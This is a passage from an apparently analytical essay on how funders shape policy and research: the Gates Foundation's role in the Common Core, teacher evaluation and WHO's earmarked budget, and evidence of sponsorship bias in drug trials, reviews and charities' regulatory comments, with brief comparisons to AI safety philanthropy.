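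A group working as a contractor may agree with its client, but it has little room to say halfway through that the plan is wrong. Another informant remembered a senior Gates employee remarking, with a twinkle in the eye, how lucky it was that the Obama administration's education agenda matched the foundation's. The anecdote is evidence that staff thought they had influenced the administration, which is weaker than evidence that they had. Readers can't check anonymous accounts, though staff would probably have said much less under their own names. Tompkins-Stange concluded that most of them meant well but had blind spots about their own power.

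### The Common Core

The Common Core is a set of standards for what American pupils should be able to do in mathematics and English in each school year. States and districts choose the lessons and textbooks. Before it, every state wrote its own standards, and efforts to create national ones under Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton had failed.

In the summer of 2008, Gene Wilhoit, who led an association of state school chiefs, and David Coleman, a campaigner for common standards, took the idea to Bill and Melinda Gates in Seattle and asked for money. The fullest account of what followed is Lyndsey Layton's Washington Post investigation, reprinted by Portside as *How Bill Gates Pulled Off the Swift Common Core Revolution*, which puts the foundation's spending on the standards and the campaign for them at more than $200 million. Education Week's *Gates Reaffirms K-12 Priorities* (2015)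 gives only $90 million for "educational standards", probably because it leaves out much of the campaign.

Money went to both national teachers' unions, the US Chamber of Commerce, the liberal Center for American Progress and conservatives affiliated with the American Legislative Exchange Council. The Thomas B. Fordham Institute, a conservative think tank, received $959,116 for a study that judged the proposed standards "clearly superior" to many that states already had.

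The Hunt Institute in North Carolina received more than $5 million from the Gates Foundation, whose 2009 grant was over ten times the institute's next largest donation that year. The institute coordinated more than a dozen organisations, many of them also Gates grantees. The foundation's head of policy and advocacy directed their weekly conference calls, where they discussed which states were wavering and who should travel to testify. The institute also hired a communications firm, and the groups drafted sample letters to newspapers that teachers, parents or executives could adapt. A state legislator who read several of these letters could not easily tell that they came from one campaign.

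The federal government offered a much larger incentive. In July 2009 the Obama administration announced Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion contest in which states won points for adopting common standards. Arne Duncan, the education secretary, had hired his chief of staff and another senior aide from the Gates Foundation, and the administration waived ethics rules so that such appointees could keep conferring with their former employer. (AI safety donors also pay for fellowships that place experts in Congress.) The foundation then paid consultants to help states write their applications. To get that help, a state had to meet an eight-point checklist. *Smart Money?* (Kornhaber, Barkauskas and Griffith, 2016) found that the first three points committed the state to the Common Core.

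First-round applications were due in January 2010. Kentucky adopted the standards in February, before the final text came out in June, and the other states that had promised to adopt them had until August. Within two years of the Seattle meeting, 45 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the standards, many without a vote by any elected lawmaker.

The contest probably explains why states adopted the standards so quickly better than the advocacy does. It offered over twenty times what the foundation spent, during a recession, and nearly every state adopted the standards although only 19 won awards. But the public and philanthropic money worked together. All philanthropy supplied less than half a percent of school funding in 2011, so a foundation's best route to changing schools was to help steer public money. Kentucky's education commissioner told Layton that the state could not have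 managed without the Gates grants.

Opposition came after the decision, when local Tea Party groups began protesting in the summer of 2013 against what they saw as a federal takeover. Some teachers' groups on the left objected too. By June 2014 Indiana, South Carolina and Oklahoma had pulled out of the Common Core, leaving 42 states, according to WGBH's *Tough Week for the Common Core* (2014). States that left faced tens of millions of dollars in costs for new standards, materials and training.

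### Judging teachers by test scores

Teacher evaluation is a better test of the foundation's methods because its results were properly measured at the end. The new systems combined classroom observation with a measure of pupils' progress, often called value added. A statistical model predicts each pupil's test score, mainly from earlier scores, and the teacher's value added is the average difference between the actual and predicted scores. If a class is predicted to average 60 points and averages 63, the teacher's value added is 3.

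The Gates Foundation backed research and advocacy for teacher evaluation systems and then helped pay for a trial of them, as Chalkbeat's *The Gates Foundation bet big on teacher evaluation* describes. The trial, called Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching, began in the 2009–10 school year. Three districts, in Florida, Tennessee and Pennsylvania, and four charter school organisations agreed to use teachers' ratings in decisions about hiring, training, pay, tenure and dismissal. The foundation paid $212 million of the programme's $575 million cost, and other sources, including matching funds from the districts, covered the rest.

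Race to the Top also rewarded states for tying teacher evaluations to test scores. Within a few years of its launch, more than two-thirds of states had changed how they judged teachers, before the final evaluation of the Gates trial appeared in June 2018.

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and the American Institutes for Research evaluated the programme with Gates money. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) followed the sites for six years and compared them with similar places outside the programme. The sites did most of what they had promised. They trained observers, built the combined measure and used it, to varying degrees, in staffing decisions. But by 2014–15, with minor exceptions, pupils' achievement, dropout rates and access to good teachers were not dramatically better than in the comparison sites.

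One explanation is that some principals avoided giving low scores because a low score could lead to a teacher losing tenure or a job. The evaluators suggested this, according to EdSurge's *The Gates Foundation Spent $200M Trying to Improve Teacher Performance* (2018). The new measures rated almost every teacher highly, so they were of little use for deciding whom to train, promote or dismiss.

Readers disagreed about how bad the results were. Jay Greene, an education researcher who had earlier accused the foundation of muffling dissent, argued in Education Next's *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes* that the full results were generally null to negative and that the official summary was too favorable. Supporters could reply that states across the country were overhauling teacher evaluation at the time. If the comparison schools were getting a version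 of the same reform, the study would understate its benefits.

National data make that reply hard to defend. Bleiberg, Brunner and their co-authors studied state evaluation reforms across the country and found no effect on average. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a test score gain of even 0.015 standard deviations, which would move a middle-ranked pupil up by about half a percentile. More rigorous systems did little better. The reforms may still have succeeded in some places, and in Education Next's *The Teacher Evaluation Revamp, In Hindsight*, a former Obama administration official claims that they did.

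### The funders' defence

Gates told Layton that education spends less on finding out what works than any other field. In his view, the foundation pays to develop tools, and governments decide whether to use them. He denied paying anyone to endorse the Common Core or wanting to create a market for Microsoft.

The claim to have funded neglected work is fairly convincing for the Common Core, because presidents of both parties had tried and failed to establish national standards. But it doesn't explain why the Gates Foundation paid for the standards and their promotion at the same time. Reckhow pointed out to Layton that foundations usually pay for a small pilot, let outside researchers check it and only then promote the idea.

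Grantees also kept some freedom to disagree. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had received $4 million from the foundation since 2007, but its education scholar Frederick Hess complained that dozens of states had adopted the Common Core standards before they existed. The institute also hosted the event at which Reckhow and Tompkins-Stange presented their critical paper. Tom Loveless of the Brookings Institution, another grantee, said the standards rested on "a shaky theory". These examples show that grantees faced no general ban on criticism. But both are large institutions, and an organisation as dependent on one donor as the Hunt Institute was in 2009 would have risked far more by dissenting. Kornhaber and colleagues add that researchers' need for grants discourages them from studying foundations at all, and we can't tell from published criticism how much research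 this has prevented.

The strongest evidence in the Gates Foundation's favour is the RAND report, which it commissioned, paid for and allowed to be published despite the embarrassing findings. Graduation rates had risen only modestly under an earlier programme of about $650 million to break up large high schools, and the foundation had given that up too. In 2016 its chief executive, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, admitted that it had missed an early chance to engage teachers, parents and communities. Bill Gates announced a change of course in autumn 2017, before RAND's final report came out, as Inside Philanthropy's *It's One of the Biggest Failures Yet in K-12 Philanthropy* notes.

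The foundation has been more candid than most advocates. But a foundation can abandon a reform by ending its grants, whereas a state has to pass new laws, buy new tests and retrain its teachers. The report also came too late to inform the laws that the foundation's advocacy had helped pass.

### Fast adoption and thin support

The Common Core had very broad support, including from unions and business lobbies that seldom agree, but mostly among leaders. Gates and Broad had earlier spent nearly $30 million on ED in '08, a campaign to make schools an election issue, but it failed to stir grassroots interest, according to Education Week (2012). The standards were then adopted so quickly that most teachers and parents learned of them only after the decision had been made.

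Teachers in many places also faced both reforms at once, because their new evaluations were tied to tests of the new standards. Some districts introduced the evaluations before the tests existed. Even teachers who had no objection to the standards had a personal reason to resent them. In December 2015 President Obama signed the Every Student Succeeds Act, which returned much of the control over standards and evaluation to the states.

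Principals' reluctance to give low ratings shows why thin support matters even where a law survives. A few dozen officials can adopt an evaluation system, but tens of thousands of principals have to run it, and they can make it meaningless without repealing anything. Shanker Institute's *The Rise and Fall of the Teacher Evaluation Reform Empire* adds that advocates had promised immediate and drastic gains, so that modest benefits would have looked like failure. (The institute has ties to the American Federation of Teachers, one of the two big unions.)

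Going slowly also has drawbacks. One Gates Foundation informant told Tompkins-Stange that bottom-up work seldom produced breakthrough ideas, and a five-year consultation on national standards might have failed like the earlier attempts. Most states that adopted the Common Core still had it in 2016. A funder who cared only about adoption could reasonably call that a success, though the backlash had made the name toxic on both the left and the right.

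The case for slowing down is stronger when nobody yet knows whether a policy works. The teacher evaluation trial was already under way in 2009, and states that had waited for even its early results could have avoided writing an untested system into law. Tompkins-Stange prefers the approach of the Ford Foundation, which worked with experts and teachers on school finance reform in the 1970s and had lasting success. But Ford was pursuing a different reform in a less partisan decade, so its success is only modest evidence that the same approach would have saved the Gates programme.

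## How health funders steer public bodies with earmarked money

In global health, private donors give money directly to public bodies, whereas education funders mostly tried to influence governments from outside. The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency that issues health guidance to its member states, which vote on its budget. But most of its income is now earmarked (given as restricted grants), so a donor with no vote can still change what the organisation does.

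### How earmarks bend a budget

WHO's members pay compulsory dues, called assessed contributions, which depend mainly on national income. For 2022 and 2023 together, the United States owed $219.3 million and Belize owed $9,970. WHO can spend these dues on anything in its budget. Governments, foundations, companies and other UN agencies also make voluntary contributions, and they usually specify the project the money is for.

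Member states' dues supplied three-quarters of WHO's revenue in the 1970s. In the early 1980s the states voted in the World Health Assembly to freeze dues except for inflation, and in 1993 they ended the inflation adjustment. Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer (2023), in *Flexibly funding WHO?*, found that voluntary money grew from 75% of the budget in 2010–11 to 88% in 2020–21. By then donors were tying about 89% of that money to particular projects, so they specified the use of about 78% of WHO's budget.

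The Assembly approves a budget every two years, but most of the money comes through separate agreements with donors. WHO signed 1,300 of these agreements in 2021. Here is an invented example with three programmes, in millions of dollars.

| Programme | Approved by members | Earmarked by donors | Added from dues | Actual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 100 | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Malaria | 100 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
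| Heart disease | 100 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 300 | 240 | 60 | 300 |

WHO has raised exactly what its members approved, but polio gets 30% more than they wanted and heart disease 30% less, even after WHO uses most of the dues to reduce the shortfall. If donors had instead earmarked $80 million for each programme, WHO could have topped up all three to $100 million, and the earmarks would not have affected how much each programme received. Earmarks change the allocation when a donor gives a programme more than WHO would otherwise have spent on it, or when WHO has too little unrestricted money to compensate.

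During the pandemic, in 2020–21, WHO received about $2.2 billion more than its approved budget. The extra money went mainly to emergency operations and polio, and none went to base programmes, the part of the budget that covers WHO's core work.

### The Gates Foundation and polio

The best recent figures on a single donor come from Jonathan Kennedy and Riddhi Thakrar's study of the Gates Foundation's grants to WHO from 2000 to 2024, published in BMJ Global Health in October 2025. They declared no external funding. The study counts 640 grants worth $5.5 billion, according to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*. Between 2010 and 2023, the foundation supplied 9.5% of WHO's revenue, second only to the United States. In an earlier version with data up to 2022, Kennedy and Thakrar found that the foundation had earmarked every grant.

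The amounts below come from BMJ Group and from CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*.

| Purpose of the grants | Amount | Share of $5.5bn |
|---|---|---|
| Polio | $3.2bn | 58% |
| Mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria | $296.9m | 5.4% |
| Sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV | $240.2m | 4.4% |
| Nutrition | $70.7m | 1.3% |
| Cervical cancer | $58.5m | 1.1% |
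| Smoking | $51.8m | 0.9% |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4m | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8m | 0.2% |

The Gates Foundation's 9.5% share of WHO's funding is much smaller than Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding, but in 2022 and 2023 the foundation supplied 56.5% of WHO's money for polio. A donor that provides a small share of an organisation's funding can therefore still dominate one of its programmes. Malaria, which killed nearly 500,000 people in 2015, received less than a tenth as much as polio. However, the foundation pays for a great deal of malaria work through other bodies, and only 6.4% of its grants go to WHO.

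Kennedy and Thakrar mainly object to how little of the foundation's money went to noncommunicable diseases such as cancer, diabetes and heart disease, which cause 74% of deaths worldwide. BMJ Group puts the share at less than 1%. That figure must leave out some of the grants on cervical cancer and smoking, which alone come to 2%, but the imbalance is large either way.

The number of deaths a disease causes is a poor guide to where money does the most good, though. A cheap vaccine can save a small child, while many deaths from heart disease come late in life and cost more to delay. Governments have much the same preferences as the Gates Foundation. *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* finds that 97.5% of $332 billion in disease-specific aid from 2000 to 2022 went to infectious, maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions. The Gates Foundation can't be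 the main cause of a tilt that large, but it adds to the tilt, and WHO has few other donors who might balance it.

The foundation also tries to influence what governments give. *The Gates Foundation’s network diplomacy in European donor countries* counts 261 grants, worth over $400 million, for advocacy and policy work in Britain, Germany and France between 2007 and 2024. These grants have not secured lasting government support, as Germany is planning further cuts to global health in its 2027 budget, according to Sassmannshausen (2026) in *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back*.

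Long-running earmarks create a second problem, because organisations hire staff with the money and come to depend on it. In 2017 the World Health Assembly noted "with great concern" how much WHO relied on funds from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership that includes the Gates Foundation. WHO will lose that income if the partnership eradicates polio. Some grants are now meant to soften that loss. In November 2025 the foundation committed $1,007,823 over 27 months to help WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office put its polio infrastructure to wider use, according to the foundation's grant record, *World Health Organization* (2025).

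### Scientists who share a funder

The foundation funds many organisations besides WHO. *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009) examined 1,094 grants worth $8.95 billion, awarded between 1998 and 2007. Twenty organisations shared 65% of the money. A later paper on the same grants, *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*, reports that about half went to recipients in the United States and 40% to supranational organisations.

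Malaria researchers with large Gates awards objected in a letter, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, that McCoy and colleagues had ignored subrecipients, the groups to which a grantee passes on money. They were right that the count understates how much money reached poor countries. But a clinic in Tanzania funded through an American university has to satisfy both the university and the foundation, so control is less widely spread than the money.

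In February 2008 The New York Times revealed a memo from Arata Kochi, the head of WHO's malaria programme, to the organisation's director general. Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because each one's research funding was linked to the others'. He feared that the Gates Foundation's dominance would weaken scientific peer review and could end WHO's role in making malaria policy. Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* adds that the memo also went to the heads of other health agencies, who were asked to share any similar experiences.

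The foundation rejected the argument. Tadataka Yamada, who ran its global health programme, answered, "We encourage a lot of external review," according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008). That doesn't fully answer the complaint, since outside reviewers are little help if they depend on the same money. A WHO spokeswoman said that the memo expressed one department's view. Kochi also had his own department's authority to defend, so his memo is stronger evidence that there was a conflict than that there was a cartel.

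D'Souza and Parkhurst (2018), in *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough*, used documents and 29 interviews to reconstruct a dispute that involved Kochi's department at the time, over whether to give infants preventive doses of a malaria drug at their routine vaccination visits. In 2001 a trial in Tanzania found that this cut malaria episodes by 59%. In 2003 the Gates Foundation funded a consortium of researchers, including WHO staff, that planned to have enough evidence for a policy recommendation by the end of 2005. In 2005 the consortium's policy unit opened inside WHO's malaria programme, which would have to judge the consortium's results.

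WHO's expert group endorsed the treatment in October 2006, before three of the trials had been published. When new results in early 2007 showed severe adverse reactions, WHO cancelled the next stage of approval, and the experts withdrew their endorsement in October 2007. The foundation had meanwhile commissioned its own review from the US Institute of Medicine, which some interviewees thought undermined WHO. WHO's experts backed the treatment in April 2009. Across all the trials, it reduced malaria by about 30%, half the original estimate.

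Foundation money clearly put pressure on WHO, but WHO resisted it for more than two years and changed its position when the evidence changed. The interviewees did not think the outside review had affected the final decision. The pressure may have hurt the treatment's chances. One interviewee said that people who saw the researchers as advocates began to wonder whether the researchers had looked hard enough for side effects. Another malaria treatment, for older children, went through the same department with far less conflict. Its researchers had no formal consortium with a policy goal, and a single expert meeting approved it unanimously. It also had stronger results, with a 75% reduction across trials, so the smoother process was not the only reason it was approved.

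### Who produces the statistics

In 2007 the Gates Foundation paid to create the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. The institute publishes the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how many people die or fall ill from each cause in every country. Many poor countries don't register most deaths, so researchers fill the gaps with statistical models. Officials use the study's estimates to decide which diseases to spend money on.

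When critics asked the foundation about its accountability, it replied that funding the institute would make the effects of health spending, including its own, easier to measure. The reply is fair, but it also means that the foundation pays for one of the main measures others use to judge its work. An opinion piece in The BMJ objects that the foundation has expanded private donors' power over health data without adding new ways to hold them accountable.

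There is little sign that the institute tilts its estimates to please its funder. It attributes most deaths worldwide to noncommunicable diseases, which is awkward for a foundation that mainly funds work on infections. Researchers' reliance on the institute is a more realistic worry. The study of aid disparities above, for example, sorts diseases by the Global Burden of Disease categories. If most researchers use one set of estimates, a mistake in the institute's models can spread through the field, and few rivals have the money to check it.

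### Lives saved and the accountability objection

The first argument for this money is its results. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the foundation helps pay for, supported HIV treatment for 25 million people in 2023, according to *Global partnerships in combating tropical diseases*. Governments supply most of the Global Fund's money, so the foundation deserves only part of the credit. WHO told CIDRAP that its work with the foundation and other partners had saved millions of lives, but WHO has an incentive to praise the foundation because it receives grants from it.

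Praise from critics is more persuasive. *The Gates Foundation*, published in 2008 in the activist report Global Health Watch, called the foundation unaccountable and dangerously powerful, but also compared it to a blood transfusion that had revived a dying patient. The paper credited the foundation with getting vaccines and medicines for neglected diseases into development, when companies had little reason to develop them for people who couldn't pay.

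Reported cases of wild polio have fallen by more than 99% since 1988, but most of that fall came before the foundation's first large grants. Its billions have gone towards the last few cases, which are the most expensive to prevent. That spending could still be a good investment if eradication succeeds, because the savings would continue indefinitely.

In *Just Giving* (2018), the Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich sets out the objection that foundations are unaccountable. A company that displeases its customers loses sales, and a politician who displeases voters can lose office, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. Its donor can control how it spends money for generations, and other taxpayers subsidise it through tax deductions. Reich asks why a democracy should support such concentrated private power.

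He answers that foundations can fund causes that the majority neglects, so that the government alone doesn't decide which public goods exist. He adds that they can make discoveries by running slow, risky experiments that politicians facing elections and companies with shareholders would be reluctant to try. When an experiment works, the public can decide through its government whether to adopt it.

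Reich's second argument fits vaccine research for neglected diseases very well but fits the polio grants to WHO badly, because those grants have paid for a public body's routine operations for over two decades. The argument also depends on public officials judging the experiment independently, which is harder when the funder has a policy unit in their building. The argument from variety is weaker too if scientists who disagree with a large funder keep quiet. Global Health Watch reported that people seemed scared to contradict the foundation, and all 21 experts it interviewed asked for anonymity or preferred to speak off the record. Their caution suggests fear, but anonymous complaints in a hostile report can't show how common it was.

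Governments also earmark most of their voluntary contributions to WHO. An American official who earmarks a grant answers to American voters, but not to voters in Nigeria or Pakistan, where WHO may spend it. Reich's objection therefore applies to rich governments too, though less strongly than to foundations. Kennedy and Thakrar mainly blame the member states, which kept dues too low for four decades. The foundation agrees that governments should fund and lead WHO, and told CIDRAP it hopes its own share of the funding will shrink.

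### What higher dues have achieved

In 2022 WHO's member states agreed to raise their dues to cover half of its base budget by 2030–31. An independent panel on pandemics had wanted two-thirds. Members approved an increase of 20% in 2023 and another 20% in 2025, which together would have raised dues by 44%.

The United States, the largest payer, which owed about 22% of all dues, then completed its withdrawal in January 2026. Unless the remaining members take over its share, total dues will be roughly $1.1 billion for two years, only about 12% higher than before the two increases. That would cover about a quarter of WHO's base budget for 2026–27, which it cut from a planned $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

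Dues covered a quarter of WHO's base budget in 2020–21, when that budget was about $3.8 billion, and they cover roughly the same share now. CIDRAP gives a lower starting point of 16%, but that figure matches dues as a share of the whole approved budget, including polio and emergencies. The reform has so far prevented a decline, because without the increases dues would now cover only about 18% of the base budget.

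WHO has cut its headquarters departments from 76 to 34 and lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had in early 2025, according to the Taiwanese news report *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026). China is now the largest payer of dues, but its voluntary giving was low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 林 reports that seventeen months later nobody could find a record of any payment.

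The Gates Foundation was therefore on course to become WHO's largest funder, according to Undark (2025), although both the foundation and outside experts say that it can't replace the American money. In October 2025 even the polio eradication partnership expected a 30% budget cut for 2026 and a $1.7 billion gap through 2029, according to Al Jazeera's *WHO warns $1.7bn funding shortfall threatens polio eradication efforts* (2025). Two months later donors pledged $1.9 billion, including $1.2 billion from the foundation, as Health Policy Watch's *$1.9 Billion in Pledges to Polio Eradication by Gates and Other Donors* (2025) reports. The foundation's pledge for polio alone is slightly more than all the dues WHO can expect in two years, though the partnership will share it among several organisations.

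Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and a candidate to lead WHO, wants countries to pay more. He also thinks the organisation should change its spending priorities instead of seeking replacement funds, according to CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* (2026). But WHO can freely reallocate only the money that donors haven't earmarked, so any new leader will need higher dues or looser earmarks to change those priorities.

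## How far sponsors' money changes research findings and advocates' positions

The Gates Foundation could change WHO's work without changing anyone's opinion, by paying for polio and not for heart disease. It is harder to find out whether money changes what people conclude. Medicine is a good place to look because thousands of trials, funded by different sponsors, all test whether a treatment works. Researchers compare these trials to look for sponsorship bias, a systematic tilt of research questions, results or conclusions towards the sponsor's interests.

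### Drug trials

The main comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from Cochrane, a nonprofit network that reviews medical evidence. Lundh and colleagues last updated it in 2017. Their update combined 75 papers that together compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

Studies sponsored by the manufacturer had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies. If 60 of every 100 independent trials found that a drug works, 76 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored studies also had favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often, which would raise 60 in 100 to 80. Lundh and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions, but neither margin of error includes 1, the value that would mean no difference.

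Part of this gap could be innocent. A company knows its own drugs better than outsiders do and may pay for trials of only those likely to succeed, much as a donor may fund only groups that already agree with it. But in the six papers in the review that compared studies' conclusions with their results, the two agreed less often in sponsored studies than in others, with a ratio of 0.83. Choosing better drugs can't easily explain this, because it would improve the results without giving authors a reason to write conclusions that depart from them.

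Ordinary quality checks do not reveal sponsors' influence on findings. Sponsored studies did about as well as independent ones on random assignment, patient follow-up and reporting of all outcomes, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry money. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone (279 of 303) and in 80% of those with mixed funding (85 of 106). The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9, because the odds of a favourable result were 11.6 to 1 in the first group and about 4 to 1 in the second. The ratio of probabilities, which is the figure to compare with Cochrane's 1.27, is only 1.15.

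### Reviews of the same evidence

Reviewers of the same question can read the same papers, so they should usually reach similar conclusions. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) compared 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, authors with ties to the tobacco industry were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

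The 88 is also an odds ratio. If 90% of the authors with ties and 10% of the others had called passive smoking harmless, the odds ratio would be 81, but the first group would be only nine times as likely to say so. That would still be a very large difference. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them, so most readers could not take the funding into account.

*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) compared systematic reviews on sugary drinks and weight gain by whether their authors had food industry ties. It covered 17 reviews with 18 conclusions, which two researchers classified without knowing about the authors' funding. Five of the six conclusions from authors with industry ties reported no clear link between the drinks and weight gain, compared with two of the other twelve. Industry had paid for four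 of the six reviews with ties, and three of those four included a statement that the company had no part in choosing or interpreting studies.

The numbers are small, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 19. But the one exception among the six is suggestive, because it was written by researchers with a tie to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which had no obvious reason to defend sugary drinks.

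Reviews of artificial sweeteners show a similar split. Eighteen of the 22 reviews whose authors had a financial conflict of interest reached favourable conclusions, compared with 1 of the 9 whose authors had none (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020, *Correction*). The original paper had misprinted the second figure as 4 of 9.

### How a sponsor can tilt a study

Lisa Bero, who worked on several of these studies, and her Cochrane co-authors say a sponsor can affect research through the framing of the question, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" (Medical Xpress, 2017).

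Sponsors' influence on which questions get studied is the hardest kind to object to, because every resulting study may be accurate. Fabbri and colleagues examined research projects sponsored by the food industry. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, about 40% concerned lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity and diabetes, while 10% concerned highly processed food. An official who reads this literature could easily conclude that exercise matters more, when it only received more funding. *The ‘snowball effect’* cites Fabbri and colleagues for the broader claim that industry money moves whole fields towards commercially useful topics. But *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some researchers find no significant skew, and that both sides rely on surveys, interviews and case studies, in which scientists may overlook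 outside influences on their own choices.

A sponsor can also make a favorable result more likely by choosing what its drug is tested against. Most of the industry-funded trials in a 2006 overview compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug, so they could not show that a competitor's drug was better.

Researchers can also skew findings during the analysis. If they measure ten unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. They can then present that outcome as the one they set out to test. A protocol written in advance makes this switch visible. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes discrepancies between the protocols and published reports of company trials, citing work by Vedula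 and colleagues on internal documents about the drug gabapentin.

Selective publication alone could fully explain Cochrane's ratio. Of the 100 trials above, 60 favour the drug. If a company published all 60 but held back 21 of the other 40, 60 of the 79 published trials, or 76%, would be favourable. Nobody would have altered any data, and inspecting any single published trial would reveal nothing wrong. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* lists this kind of suppression among the likely causes of the bias.

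The last point at which funding can influence a paper is the wording of its conclusions. Most of the sugary drink reviews with industry ties reported that the evidence on weight was inconclusive, a judgment that is very hard to prove wrong. None reported that the drinks were good for people's weight.

Policy researchers make the same kinds of choices. This invented example shows how a set of studies might be tilted if a donor favoured licences for AI companies.

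| Stage | What the donor or researcher does |
|---|---|
| Question | Studies how to design a licence, but not whether to have one |
| Comparison | Sets licensing against no regulation at all, instead of against liability law |
| Analysis | Tries several estimates of companies' costs and keeps the lowest |
| Publication | Leaves an unwelcome report in draft |
| Wording | Calls mixed findings "promising" |

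Policy research may be easier to bias than a drug trial, because think tanks seldom write down in advance what they will measure and how.

### What charities tell regulators

Nobody runs randomised trials of advocacy, but American regulators keep records that researchers can use instead. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it must publish the draft and invite comments, usually for 30 to 60 days, and it then explains how it dealt with them. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched the comments from 2003 to 2016 with the grants in corporate foundations' tax returns. It covered 892 large companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received money from corporate foundations and commented on at least one rule.

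Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and charity with the same pair in other years. This removes any lasting agreement between the two and leaves only what changed around the time of a grant. A simple comparison of pairs with and without grants would mostly reflect which charities companies choose to fund. A drug company's foundation, for example, probably gives to health charities, and both will comment on health rules whether or not the grant has any effect.

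They found that a company and a charity were 76% more likely to comment on the same rule in the year of a grant or the year after it. Only 0.175% of all possible pairs do so in a given year, and a recent grant adds 0.133 percentage points. With the strictest controls, the 76% increase fell to 46%. Under those controls, grants made the year after a comment showed no such link, so companies were probably not rewarding charities for comments they had already made.

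Bertrand and colleagues then compared the charities' comments with their donors'. Their software scored how similar two comments were based on their words, giving rare words more weight. After a grant, a charity's comment was more similar to its donor's than was usual for that pair, by 6.1% of a standard deviation. This small shift would move an average pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd. Even with 71,195 pairs of comments, the result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers use.

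Similar words can carry opposite messages, so Bertrand and colleagues also counted negative terms. Grants had no measurable effect on how closely a charity's tone matched the company's. The researchers take this as a sign that the similar wording was not hiding disagreement. It also means the large dataset contains no direct evidence that charities changed sides.

The regulators seem to have noticed the grantees' comments. If one of a company's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's comment by about 16% of a standard deviation. Among agencies that usually name commenters, companies whose grantees had commented were more than twice as likely to be named. Across all agencies, the effects on naming were much smaller and some were not significant. The results were almost the same after controlling for what each company spent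 on lobbying the agency. Still, a company that cares unusually strongly about a rule may both write a better comment and fund more allies, so the grantees' comments may not explain the whole difference.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for these patterns. Charities may change their comments in return for money, which would be influence. Or companies may find charities that already agree with them on an upcoming rule and fund them so they can comment, which would be selection. The data fit selection at least as well as influence, because the evidence that grants affect which charities comment is much stronger than the evidence that they affect what those charities write. Either way, a regulator can be misled if it treats a company and its grantee as independent sources.

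The case studies in *Hall of Mirrors* contain clearer signs of influence.

- The American Association of Pediatric Dentistry had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. After a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation, it described the evidence as "unclear".
- Save the Children campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks until 2010, when it stopped. It had received over $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo the year before.
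- The Florida branch of the NAACP, which had received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light, filed comments taken word for word from the company's lobbying materials. Its director later said it was clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities.
- The coal company Peabody stopped funding the NAACP's St. Louis branch after the branch criticised fossil fuels to the Environmental Protection Agency. "We only give money to our friends," the company explained.

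These cases show that sponsors sometimes get something in return for their grants, but not how often. Journalists, litigants and campaigners uncovered them because they looked bad, and some of these investigators had sponsors too. The Energy and Policy Institute, which documented many of the utility cases, gets its money from charities that support climate action, according to Chicago Booth. Most corporate giving probably has no political aim. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that about 6.3% of it does, which is still 2.5 times what companies gave through their political action committees.

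Research and policy groups commented more often than other charities, but a grant did less to prompt them to comment. This difference is mildly reassuring for think tanks, but it was at best marginally significant, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

### Climate sceptics and their donors

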